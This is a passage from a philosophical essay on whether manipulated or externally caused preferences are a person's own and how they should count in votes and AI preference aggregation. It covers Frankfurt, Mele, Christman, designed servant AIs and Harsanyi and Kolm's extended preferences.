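Frankfurt, whose idea of identification Dworkin and Arrington both used, would see no difference between Ann and Beth. His test is roughly this:

*A desire is a person's own if they want to have it, are wholeheartedly behind it, and it fits well enough with the rest of their mind.*

On Frankfurt's view, the cause of a desire doesn't affect whether it is a person's own. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that, as far as responsibility goes, "it really does not matter how he got that way." Ownership would then be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a snapshot property, like weight, which an object has regardless of how it came to have it. Frankfurt accepted what this implies about manipulation. In 1975 he discussed a devil with a neurologist's skills. If the devil keeps interfering with someone's thoughts, the victim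 isn't free. But if he installs a stable character and leaves it alone, the victim may be as free and responsible as anyone else. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) defends views like Frankfurt's against those on which a person's history matters, and *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also argues that how people acquired their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility.

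Mele thinks that Beth's history matters. In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he argued that a person does not hold a value autonomously if, roughly, all of these are true:

1. They acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for controlling their own mental life, such as the capacity to weigh reasons.
2. As a result, they are practically unable to get rid of it.
3. They didn't arrange the bypassing themselves.
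4. They have never had other values that would support their identifying with it, apart from values that someone installed in the same way.

Beth meets all four conditions and Ann doesn't meet the first. In 2019 Mele proposed a narrower condition for when manipulation removes responsibility for an action. It requires that the victim's old values, for which they were responsible, ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. The condition fits another of his examples, a woman who worked hard to become kind and wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. It may not fit Beth, who even before the dean got involved could easily have wanted to finish a review one evening.

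John Christman proposed a third test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), which depends on the person's attitude to the process:

*A desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. Their reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of influences that impair it.*

In later work, Christman asked whether people would feel alienated from a value if they reflected on how they came to have it. This is close to the test Crisp applied to advertising. Under Christman's test, the same sort of history can disqualify one person's value and not another's.

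Christman's two versions may give different results for Beth. She would have resisted the brainwashers if she had known about them, so her new values fail the 1991 test. But if we tell her now, she will judge the brainwashing using values copied from Ann. Whether Beth's values are her own would then depend partly on what Ann thinks of brainwashing.

Beth might hear the whole story and thank the dean. Frankfurt would accept her approval. Mele wouldn't, because it rests on values the brainwashers installed. For Christman, it would depend on whether they had damaged her ability to reflect. If they had made her unable to criticise what they did, her approval would show only how thorough they had been, as the gay man's approval does in Pettigrew's example. Her approval is harder to dismiss if she reasons as well as before but starts from different values. It also becomes more convincing with time,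 because after twenty years of friendships and discoveries that she owes to philosophy, she might have reasons for her way of life that didn't come from the brainwashers.

Cyr compares Beth with a religious convert. A despicable man "sees the light", finds that he has new values, and does something good because of them. He is presumably wholehearted, and converts seldom feel alienated from a value just because it came from their conversion. Applying Mele's test requires knowing how the man's values changed. His own judgment played a part if he had been ashamed of himself for years and the experience made him face it, but not if a seizure simply replaced his values.

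| Are the values the person's own? | Beth | Beth, if she approves | The convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christman, later version | Depends on how she reacts to the truth | Yes, if she can still reflect properly | Usually |
| Mele, 1995 | No | No, unless she has since found reasons of her own | Depends on how the conversion worked |

### Can values be partly one's own?

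Frankfurt's supporters can point out that nobody's character is entirely their own work. Ann may have chosen to develop her love of philosophy, but she chose because of earlier traits, and the first of those came from her genes and her parents. Cyr argues that if anyone is ever responsible for anything, people must at some point be responsible for acting on a character they did nothing to shape. Beth can therefore be responsible for acting on her new character, even though she did nothing to shape it.

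Mele can answer that Beth isn't like someone just starting out, because she had spent years forming values that the dean then destroyed. But this is a clearer explanation of why the dean wronged her than of why her new values aren't her own.

Cyr concludes that history affects how responsible people are but can't by itself remove their responsibility. The more someone's character is due to luck, the less control they have over acts that come from it. Beth is therefore responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann. The convert likewise deserves some credit for his good deed, but less than a man who made himself good. Cyr thinks this is also why we soften towards a film villain when we learn about his childhood.

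The philosopher Marcela Herdova argues that people can't rationally choose a major change in their values for the reasons that would justify it, because they appreciate those reasons only after they have changed. If she is right, such changes are more like manipulation than we like to think, and a historical rule that excluded Beth's vote might also have to exclude the votes of many people who had been through war, parenthood or religious conversion. Cyr accepts the comparison and thinks it favours his view, since he can give these people partial credit.

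Partial responsibility does not justify a partial vote, because responsibility and voting weight have different purposes. A man who converted suddenly may deserve less praise for his generosity than someone who worked at it, but that is no reason to give him half a say in whether the town allows a new church. If Beth had half a vote, the library would still win, by 2.5 to 2.

### A taste for Johnny Cash

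Doctors have already changed a man's taste in music by stimulating his brain, though they didn't mean to. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, with his consent, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. His score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He became calm and confident, and started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

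Music had never been very important to him. For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years without getting tired of it. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally went off, he ignored Cash without noticing and went back to his old favourites.

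Mantione and colleagues considered whether he had merely acquired a new obsession. They thought he hadn't, because he enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety before listening and felt no discomfort when something prevented him from listening. The songs made him feel like the hero of a film, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the stimulation had changed his taste in music directly or had made him confident enough to enjoy that feeling. This is only one patient, but his old tastes returned when the stimulation stopped, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

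The new taste seems to be his own by Frankfurt's test. He was enthusiastic about it, and it suited the person he had become. The stimulation was continuous, but the doctors had settled on fixed settings, so it was closer to the devil giving someone a stable character than to constant interference. His taste for the Rolling Stones when the stimulators were off could pass the same test.

He would probably pass Christman's test too. He knew about the connection, remarking that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS" (deep brain stimulation), and it doesn't seem to have bothered him. He presumably said this with the stimulators on, though, and a stricter test would also require his view with them off.

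Mele's conditions are harder to apply. If the electrodes acted directly on the patient's taste, they bypassed his capacities for control. If they only made him more confident, he responded to the music much as anyone in a better mood would. He arranged the stimulation, but he didn't ask for a new taste in music. He could get rid of the taste by switching off the stimulators, but his illness would presumably return.

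By Elster's test, Mr. B. hadn't learned that Johnny Cash was better, because his preference reversed when the stimulation stopped. But this wouldn't matter much to a family choosing the music for his birthday. They should play Cash, as long as the stimulator is working.

In Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", a brain tumour and its treatment leave a man unable to enjoy anything. Doctors give him artificial brain tissue based on the brains of 4,000 dead people, which makes him like almost everything. They then give him a way to adjust his own preferences. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, uses the story to examine Frankfurt's account. The man agrees to all of it, so he isn't a victim like Beth. But when he first adjusts his tastes, he has only strangers' tastes to guide him. If his later tastes are his own, it must be because people can make values their own after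 acquiring them, as Beth might over twenty years.

### What people think about manipulation

Several experiments have tested whether people judge a manipulated person differently from someone whose circumstances or character had another cause. These experiments measure judgments of blame or responsibility, not of how much a preference should count.

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw told 78 people about a government that destroyed farm machinery and food stores. Hungry workers then raided a village, stole food and killed people. In one version the government planned both the destruction and the raid, and in the other it destroyed the supplies by accident. The workers knew nothing about the plan, so their situation was the same in both versions. Readers blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid, with an average rating of 4.35, compared with 5.32 when the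 destruction was an accident.

In a second study, with 334 people, the government planned an attack in every version of the story. Readers blamed the workers slightly less if they attacked the intended village (3.89) than if they attacked a different one (4.27). In another study, 300 people each read one of four stories, and blame ratings were 4.20 with a plan and 5.15 without. When there was a plan, people agreed more strongly that the planner had "made" the others act, but they didn't see the situation as a stronger cause.

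In these studies, the planner changed people's situation rather than their values, and the studies compared a plan with a human accident rather than a natural cause. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports a more direct comparison by Adam Feltz, who found that people excuse someone "manipulated" by a brain tumour less than someone manipulated by another person.

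Murray and Lombrozo also ran seven experiments of their own, with 480 people in each, to find out which features of manipulation matter. In one story from the first experiment, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a cup of coffee on a table below. The pill makes a businessman at the table want to kill a man named Cedric, and he does. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman chooses to kill Cedric rather than be scalded. Across all the stories, people rated the manipulated killer's responsibility at 3.52 out of 7, against 5.74 for a killer whose action had a non-human cause.

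That comparison changes several things at once, so later experiments varied them one at a time. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a human acting accidentally or something non-human. When the tourist planned Cedric's death, participants rated a businessman who meant to kill somewhat less responsible (4.87) than when the tourist merely foresaw it (5.44). The tourist's method made a much bigger difference. When he planned the death and brought it about by splashing hot coffee, the rating was 5.42, but when he used the drug, it was 3.63.

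People therefore seem to care about bypassing, as Mele does, and less about whether someone intended the result. This is a reason to be suspicious of electrodes and drugs even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone, and less suspicious of a manipulator who only changes a person's options.

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, found results that are easier for Frankfurt to accept. He asked 240 people about Bill, who hates Mrs. White, kills her after careful thought and has no regrets. Half read that Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, had raised Bill from infancy to want her dead. The other half read that another family adopted Bill before Dr. Z could start, and that he came to hate her by chance. In the first group, 36% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91% in the second.

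Sripada also found that participants who thought Bill was less free tended to think that he had false information or that killing wasn't what the real Bill wanted. In a statistical model, these beliefs accounted for 82% of the effect of the manipulation on judgments about free will, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance. In a second study, Sripada told 120 people that Dr. Z had raised Bill, but also that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White and wasn't under an irresistible impulse. This time 66% thought he had killed her of his own free will.

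So most people will call someone free despite a manipulated upbringing if his mind is otherwise in good order, though 66% is well below 91%. Sripada attributes the gap to a belief that the real Bill didn't want to kill. But two of the three questions he used to measure this belief also mentioned Dr. Z. One asked whether Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", which readers could hardly agree with if Dr. Z had done nothing. The questions therefore partly measured which story people had read. Björnsson's data in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* suggest that most of the effect of manipulation doesn't depend on such beliefs.

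### What to do about Beth's vote

We might excuse the businessman because he was a victim, but it would be odd to ignore his later wishes for that reason. Beth is a victim too. If the department excludes her, the vote is tied, and if it restores her old preference, the garden wins. Either way, the dean loses the vote he gained, but Beth doesn't get the library she now wants.

Beth has a better case than Cal for having her old preference restored, because she had thought about her values for years and the dean gave her no chance to defend them. If the procedure is reversible, the department might postpone the vote and offer Beth a reversal. If she refuses, Frankfurt and Mele would disagree about changing her back by force, as well as about the garden. Frankfurt's test suggests that this would be a second assault on a woman with values of her own, while Mele's suggests that it might rescue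 her.

If nobody can undo the procedure, Beth will have Ann's values for the rest of her life. Anyone who cares about her will have to help her live by them, at least in decisions that mostly affect her, such as whether she may keep her office light on until midnight. The vote is different because the dean changed her to get more work out of the department, and her colleagues have to live with the result. They could reasonably count her old preference in the vote instead of her new one.

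### Servants who want to serve

The dean overwrote values that Beth already had. Someone who designs a new mind overwrites nothing. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, defends making artificial people who want to do our chores. As John Danaher sets out the thesis in an article for the technology ethics institute IEET, a robot could be a person in the full moral sense, and someone could design it to be a dedicated servant without wronging it. The argument is roughly:

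1. A robot that wants to do laundry gets what it wants by doing laundry.
2. It gives up no other life for this, because without the design it wouldn't exist.
3. Its desires came from a designer, but human desires also come from causes people didn't choose, such as genes and upbringing.
4. So making the robot and letting it do the laundry doesn't wrong it.

The robot can pass Frankfurt's test if it is wholehearted about laundry. It can pass Christman's too, though its designer may also have decided how it would feel about being designed. Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs and values already in place. He isn't sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own, because his view requires only that people lack a certain kind of history. But he also gives Athena a robust ability to shed any of her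 values, which a robot that could never lose interest in laundry would not have.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza make a similar ability part of their proposal in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They are especially worried about AI systems that deserve as much moral consideration as humans but cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers, such as a conscious space probe that wants to fly into the Sun to collect data. They propose that designers give such minds self-respect, meaning a proper appreciation of their own worth, and the freedom to explore values other than the ones the designers would like them to have. The probe would lack self-respect even if its indifference to its own death had come about by chance, because self-respect concerns the content of a mind's values. The freedom to explore concerns what a mind can do with its values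 after it gets them.

Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen's supporters can reply that until the designer has finished, nobody exists whose autonomy could be violated. But people can wrong someone who doesn't exist yet, for example by hiding a bomb that will go off in a hundred years. The bomb's victim would have existed without the bomb, though, while the robot wouldn't exist without a designer. Bales's objection is therefore more convincing if the designer could have made much the same robot with more freedom and chose not to.

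If such robots existed and had interests, it would be a mistake to discount their desire to do laundry when deciding how they should spend their days. A family that gave its robot half the week off to respect its autonomy might make it miserable. But the designer can't use the robot's enthusiasm to show that making it was right, for the same reason that the sponsor couldn't cite Cal's enthusiasm for a stadium. If the robot also shares its manufacturer's preferences in elections, counting those preferences in full gives the manufacturer an extra vote, and each copy of the robot would add another.

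Giving a robot's preferences full weight may also protect it too little. A robot that wants no rest, pay or company will get none of them from a rule that adds up preferences. The widows in the village also asked for too little, but we could try to work out what they would have wanted in better circumstances. We have no comparable baseline for a robot, because it wouldn't exist without its designer's choices. Schwitzgebel and Garza's freedom to explore offers a practical substitute, since the robot could try other ways of living and then say what it wants, but this still depends on the designer having made it curious enough to try them.

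Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, faces a version of this problem. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and values it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic uses the document in training and acknowledges there that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of the constitution, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. Anthropic also notes that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude's attitudes can be its own in the sense of being coherent, rational and endorsed.

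That hope is close to Frankfurt's view. It is consistent with the caution about evidence, because a value can belong to the mind that endorses it even if the endorsement is weak evidence that the value is good. Anthropic also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees. Disagreement would be more informative than endorsement, because the training pushes Claude toward agreement.

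## How far back to look

One question from the 2011 discussion of Armstrong's model is still open: if a parent alters a child's utility function in the womb, should the child benefit?

Suppose an AI will one day decide what to do with an island that belongs to Tess, Umar and Vi. It will scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up. While pregnant with Tess, her mother learns about this and has a doctor edit the embryo so that Tess will value a forest at 0.3 instead of 0.6.

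| | Beach | Forest | Farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess with the edit | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Tess without the edit | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Umar | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Vi | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The beach wins by 1.9 to 1.8 with the edit, but the forest would have won by 2.1 to 1.9 without it. The numbers are the same as for Dora and her housemates. Tess gains as Dora did, and Umar and Vi both lose. But Tess has done nothing to get her way, whereas Dora spent a month with a bad-tempered cat to get hers.

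If the AI uses the preferences Tess would have had without the edit, she gets a forest that she values at only 0.3. Without the edit, she would have got the same forest and valued it at 0.6. A mother who knew about this rule and cared about Tess would therefore not edit the embryo. But a mother who didn't know about the rule, or didn't believe the AI would follow it, might go ahead with the edit, and Tess would be worse off.

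Tess's indifference to forests may still be her own, even though a doctor put it there. If she had valued the forest at 0.6, that would have been due to genes she didn't choose either.

### The regress

Anyone who wants to discount Tess's preference because it came from outside her has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to everyone:

1. A preference counts in full only if it formed properly.
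2. Every preference comes either from the person's earlier values or from something outside them.
3. A preference that comes from outside did not form properly.
4. A preference that comes from earlier values formed properly only if those values did.
5. Nobody has been choosing values for ever, so everyone's first values came from outside.
6. So no preference counts in full.

People run into this problem whenever they try to reward a creditable history. In the 2011 discussion, someone suggested that the AI could simulate a bargain between everyone on Earth, but worried that this would favour the rich. Another participant replied that some people are rich because they saved. But others inherited their money, won it or stole it, and saving is harder for some people than for others. One commenter guessed that avoiding financial trouble might require a very poor person to put off what they want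 80% of the time, and a rich person only 10%.

The philosopher Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, from *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), has the same structure. What people do depends on what they are like. To be truly responsible for what they do, they would have to be truly responsible for what they are like, at least mentally. That would require them to have chosen to be that way, and they could choose only by using principles they already had. They would then have to be responsible for those principles, and so on. Strawson thinks it makes no difference whether determinism is true, because nobody is responsible for the results of chance either.

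Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean the kind that could make it fair to send some people to heaven and others to hell. Having a say in what happens to an island requires much less. Even if no preference counts in full, the result may not change. If every preference counted half, the beach would still beat the forest, by 0.95 to 0.9. If no preference counted at all, every total would be zero and the AI couldn't choose. The regress would be a reason to favour Umar over Tess only if he had done more to form his values than she did to form hers.

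Christman's and Mele's tests avoid the regress because a preference passes unless something went wrong in how it was formed. Other philosophers have tried to explain how people can come to shape themselves even though they didn't make themselves.

Joel Feinberg discussed an apparent paradox in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Parents who want their daughter to determine her own life first have to decide what sort of person she will be when she does so. Feinberg answered that children help form themselves almost from the start. A small child's temperament affects how her parents treat her, and what she chooses at four affects what she is like at five. Her contribution is tiny at first and grows gradually, so she never has to create herself from nothing.

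This is a good description of growing up, but it doesn't fully answer the regress. If a child's choice can only be as much her own as the character behind it, and she starts with a character that isn't her own, she will never make a choice that is. Feinberg also needs to claim that a child adds something of her own when she chooses between two things she likes, even though she didn't choose to like them. This seems plausible to anyone who has watched a four-year-old choose, but Strawson would deny it.

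In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Robert Noggle rejected the idea behind the third step. He argued that outside influence is objectionable when it bypasses a self that already exists, as the dean's brainwashers bypassed Beth's. A newborn does not yet have a self to bypass. Her first values can come from genes and parents and still be her own, because they make up her self. Later changes to her values are her own only if they come about through that self.

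If Noggle is right, Tess's indifference to forests is as much her own as an inborn taste would be. But whether her mother's plan should succeed still depends on what the rule encourages parents to do and on what Umar and Vi lose by it.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

Noggle's answer relies on a distinction between forming someone's values and interfering with them later. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), the philosopher Derk Pereboom described four cases that cast doubt on whether such distinctions matter. In all of them, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He approves of his desire to kill her and could have responded to better reasons if there had been any, so he passes Frankfurt's test and several others.

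1. Neuroscientists made Plum and use a device like a radio to control his thoughts directly, which leads him to reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists made Plum and programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, but can no longer control him.
3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum is an ordinary man with an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything, including his selfish reasoning.

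Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between successive cases is large enough to make Plum responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth case either. In 2008 Michael McKenna replied that one can also start from the fourth case. If an ordinary man in a deterministic world can be responsible, and the differences between the cases don't matter, Plum is responsible even when scientists control him by radio.

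The differences that might seem to matter here are differences of degree. The scientists with the radio never stop interfering, whereas a child can argue with a strict family and may remember the arguments later. But a family could be so strict that nobody ever argued, and the scientists could use their radio only once.

Suppose Plum ends up wanting a stadium instead of wanting to kill Ms White. If the differences between the four cases don't matter, the town has to count his preference in all of them or in none. Pereboom is willing to stop blaming people altogether, and thinks society could still protect itself from dangerous people. But if the town stopped counting preferences, somebody would still have to decide what to build. The need to count some preferences is a reason to start from the ordinary case, as McKenna does, and to require a special reason before excluding anyone.

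Mele's zygote argument comes closer to the case of Tess. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), he imagined a goddess called Diana who lives in a deterministic universe and can predict everything that will happen in it. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, inside a woman named Mary, because she wants a certain event to occur thirty years later. The zygote grows into Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he considers what to do, reaches a judgement and acts on it, and this brings about the event Diana wanted. The argument is:

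1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, the difference between Ernie's zygote and an ordinary one doesn't matter to freedom or responsibility.
3. So in a deterministic universe, nobody is free or responsible for anything.

Mele doesn't commit to the first premise. Under Mele's test, Ernie's values can be his own, because Ernie had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she made him.

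Suppose the event Diana wanted was Ernie's vote for a stadium. An identical zygote formed by chance would have grown into an identical man, who would have voted the same way for the same reasons. It is hard to see how one of these men could own his preference if the other doesn't. But if the town counts Ernie's vote, Diana has a reason to make more such zygotes, whereas counting the other man's vote wouldn't increase the number of stadium supporters born by chance.

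There is therefore a principled difference between a manipulator and ordinary causes, even when they produce the same person, because only the manipulator can respond to the rule. This fits the proposal to cancel only strategic decisions, and it doesn't require settling whether Ernie is free.

The line isn't perfectly sharp, because unplanned causes can also respond to a rule, though more slowly. Suppose a country has several religions with different attitudes to compromise, and its rule keeps rewarding the least accommodating one. That religion gets the buildings and holidays it wants, attracts more members and outlasts the others. After two centuries, many people might hate compromise because of the rule, though nobody planned it.

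### Comparing the stopping points

Here is what would happen on the island if the inquiry stopped at different points.

| Which influences does the rule correct for? | Tess's value for the forest | Result | Who can exploit the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | Beach | Anyone who can change preferences |
| Decisions aimed at the aggregation | 0.6 | Forest | People who can hide their motives |
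| Improper influences since she became able to reflect | 0.3 | Beach | Anyone who can shape young children |
| Improper influences since birth | 0.3 | Beach | Anyone who can alter embryos |
| Everything, without limit | None | No choice | Whoever decides when the rule can't |

Looking back only to the point when people become able to reflect on their values fits Noggle's account, but it would encourage persuaders to start earlier. The company that gave Cal a free scarf could give scarves to toddlers instead, who would love football before they were old enough for the rule to protect them. Governments that write textbooks could move their lessons from high school to nursery school. People also become able to reflect gradually, so somebody would have to pick a cutoff age, and persuaders would gain by finishing just before it.

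Birth is easier to date, but it makes even less difference to what people are like. If Tess's mother had waited a week and given her newborn daughter a drug with the same effect, the rule would correct for it. The rule also can't use the preferences people had at birth, because newborns have no view about islands. Birth can only set how far back the rule looks for faulty influences, and someone still has to decide which influences are faulty.

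If the rule corrects for decisions aimed at the aggregation, it doesn't need a set cutoff date. The inquiry goes back only to when someone first expected the rule to be used. For a town vote announced in March, that is probably March. For CEV, it can't be earlier than the idea itself, which Yudkowsky published in 2004. A patriot who had ten children in 1900 to strengthen the nation may have changed what humanity wants, but wasn't trying to influence an AI.

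This is the only stopping point in the table that removes the mother's reason for the edit, and it does so only if the rule considers other people's decisions as well as Tess's, since Tess decided nothing. It also leaves some losses uncorrected. Suppose her mother had the embryo edited because the family owned a beach house and she wanted a child who would enjoy it. The beach still wins, and Umar gets nothing he values. He loses as much as if the mother had planned for the beach to win. But he would also lose as much if Tess had inherited her tastes naturally, and a rule can't prevent every loss he suffers because other people like beaches.

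The case is harder if Tess's mother, instead of editing an embryo, had ten embryos and picked the one most likely to dislike compromises. Tess wouldn't have existed without her mother's plan, so there are no preferences she would otherwise have had. The rule could use the preferences that another child would have had, but it would then count somebody who was never born instead of Tess. It seems better to count Tess's preferences and regulate what parents may select for, as with the quotas that Shulman and Bostrom considered for digital copies.

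### Putting every cause into the ranking

All these stopping points assume that people with different histories will want different things. Harsanyi and the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm thought that if we took the causes of people's preferences fully into account, the disagreement would disappear.

Their proposal uses extended preferences, such as a preference for being Umar with a farm over being Vi with a forest. The argument is roughly this:

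1. If two people have different preferences, something caused the difference, such as their genes, education or experiences.
2. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences.
3. These causes can themselves be part of what people rank. Someone can compare a life of adventure, together with everything that gives a person a taste for adventure, with a quiet life and everything that gives a person a taste for quiet.
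4. If every cause is part of what people rank, nothing remains to make their rankings differ.
5. So everyone ranks these complete positions in the same way.

If this worked, the shared ranking would make different people's positions comparable, which Harsanyi needed for his weighted sum. It would also remove the need to decide how far back to look, because it would already include everything.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that the fourth step is a mistake. A cause helps determine how a person ranks things, while an object is one of the things ranked. The same thing can be both, but including a cause among the things ranked doesn't stop it from influencing the person who ranks them.

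Broome found a simpler version of the mistake in a 1978 paper by Menahem Yaari, who later asked people about grapefruits and avocados. Yaari was modelling addiction. Suppose that the more whisky a woman drank yesterday, the more she wants today. Her utility today is

U = (yesterday's whisky × today's whisky) + today's bread.

She has 3 glasses of whisky and 4 slices of bread today.

| Whisky yesterday | U | U divided by yesterday's whisky |
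|---|---|---|
| 1 glass | 7 | 7 |
| 2 glasses | 10 | 5 |

Yesterday's whisky is the same for everything she can choose today, so dividing U by it doesn't change how she ranks today's options. The function in the last column therefore represents her preferences as well as U does. A second glass yesterday looks good for her by U but bad for her by the other function. Neither function shows whether she is glad she drank it, because yesterday's whisky is only a cause in both.

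### Olga and Neil

The same problem arises with whole lives. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) adapt Broome's example of an academic and a financier. Olga cares more about understanding things than about money, and Neil cares more about money.

| | Olga prefers | Neil prefers |
|---|---|---|
| An academic's life or a banker's life | The academic's | The banker's |
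| The same lives, each with the values that suit it | The academic's | The banker's |
| The same lives, each with those values and everything that caused them | The academic's | The banker's |

Olga knows that if she had Neil's history, she would love banking. She still doesn't want to be a person who loves banking, because she now cares about understanding. Neil feels the same way about being an academic. As Broome writes of his own academic values, "Since those are my values, I cannot escape them." Adding more causes to the description of the options doesn't change what Olga and Neil care about when they compare them.

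If we avoided the disagreement by having each person judge only their own life, we would need a common scale to compare Olga's utility in her life with Neil's in his. The argument was supposed to provide that scale.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, suggests why Harsanyi and Kolm's argument is tempting. If Olga and Neil both knew all the laws of psychology, they would agree in their predictions of how well each life would satisfy the person living it. But they could still prefer different lives, because predicting a preference is different from having it. Mongin imagines a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker who would each rather be the other. They could have these preferences even if they understood each other perfectly.

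Mongin also notices that when Harsanyi defended the shared ranking in 1977, he switched from preferences to amounts of utility. Harsanyi argued that psychological laws determine how much utility a position gives someone with a certain history, so the function that gives this amount "must be the same for all individuals". Mongin accepts this if utility means satisfaction. But it doesn't follow that anybody prefers the position that gives more satisfaction.

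Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, is more sympathetic to Kolm. He splits Kolm's claim into two parts. The first is that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference. The second, which is much stronger, is that everyone would rank complete positions the same way. Hammond sketches a mathematical way of describing people that might allow a person's type to be both a cause and an object of preference. But he finds no formal justification for the second part, which is the one the argument depends on.

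### Kolm's reply

Kolm answered Broome in a 1994 article, explaining that by "fundamental preferences" he meant a ranking of how happy different people are in different situations. The most important word in his answer was "eudemonistic", which means "concerned with happiness". It was misspelled in the first sentence, and Kolm (1995) published a correction in *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"*.

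Kolm (1997) explains the idea more fully in *Justice and Equity*. He wants to trace the causes of how happy or satisfied someone is, not of how they rank their options. A person's happiness depends on their situation and on their capacity to be happy in it, which depends on factors such as education, past experience and natural temperament. Psychologists can study how these causes affect happiness in people generally. Kolm agrees that knowing what causes people to rank their options as they do wouldn't be enough to determine who is happier.

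Kolm also doesn't think that we can always compare two people's happiness. We only need to do it sometimes, and he thinks we obviously can. His example is a prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 and a surfer at Malibu. He sarcastically calls it "Auschwitz agnosticism" to refuse to say which of them was happier on the ground that happiness is private. Many policies require only that we find the people who are suffering most, and he thinks this is usually all too easy.

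This is a good defence of comparing people's happiness. Kolm may have meant this all along, since according to Mongin he confirmed that his original book was about well-being. But it doesn't show that people have the same extended preferences. Olga could agree that Neil is happier than she is and still not want his life. Freud refused painkillers, though he could have agreed that they would make him more comfortable. A rule that used Kolm's ranking would go by how happy people are, but Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy requires it to go by what they want.

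Harsanyi's book contains a second argument for agreement that doesn't depend on causes. If Olga had all of Neil's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left. Neil's life would therefore be exactly as good for her as it is for Neil, and the same goes for anyone else who imagines being him. So if one life is better than another, everyone who is rational and well informed should prefer it.

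Broome accepts all of this argument except its last sentence. Rational, well-informed people can still weigh knowledge and wealth differently, and he doubts that there is a fact about which weights are correct. He thinks some lives are clearly better than others, but that the academic's and the financier's may not be comparable. The argument works only if a good life consists of a single thing, such as happiness, that we can measure in everyone.

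### Can extended preferences be useful if they differ?

If Olga and Neil rank whole positions differently, a rule could still try to combine their rankings. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, proposes something of this kind. He rejects Harsanyi's method, in which we imagine ourselves in other people's place, because some people have characteristics that we couldn't acquire without becoming somebody else. He proposes using sympathy instead, meaning care and concern for the people whose lives we are comparing. Sympathetic observers may rank lives differently, and Adler bases comparisons on many observers' rankings.

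Greaves and Lederman object that in Adler's account, an observer who compares two people's lives is really judging which of them is better off. That may be a sensible way to compare people, but it doesn't derive the comparison from preferences, which is what Harsanyi hoped to do.

They think preferences about being someone else make more sense than Adler allows. They use the philosopher David Lewis's example of a madman named Heimson, who believes he is David Hume. Heimson may know that nobody called Heimson was ever Hume and still think he himself is Hume. If people can have such beliefs about themselves, they can have such preferences too. A sane person can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus while knowing that neither is possible, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing there is no cure.

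But Greaves and Lederman don't think these preferences are a good way to compare people. One difficulty appears when people disagree about each other's lives. Imagine a surgeon and a painter who can each work long or short hours. Each prefers long hours in their own job but would prefer short hours in the other's.

| Rank | The surgeon's ranking | The painter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being the painter, short hours | Being the surgeon, short hours |
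| 2 | Being the surgeon, long hours | Being the painter, long hours |
| 3 | Being the surgeon, short hours | Being the painter, short hours |
| 4 | Being the painter, long hours | Being the surgeon, long hours |

Suppose we let each of them decide which hours are better in their own job, and otherwise follow them wherever they agree. Then the surgeon is better off with long hours than with short ones. They agree that being the surgeon with short hours is better than being the painter with long hours. The painter is better off with long hours than with short ones. And they agree that being the painter with short hours is better than being the surgeon with long hours. These rankings form a circle, which would make the surgeon with long hours better off than the surgeon with long hours.

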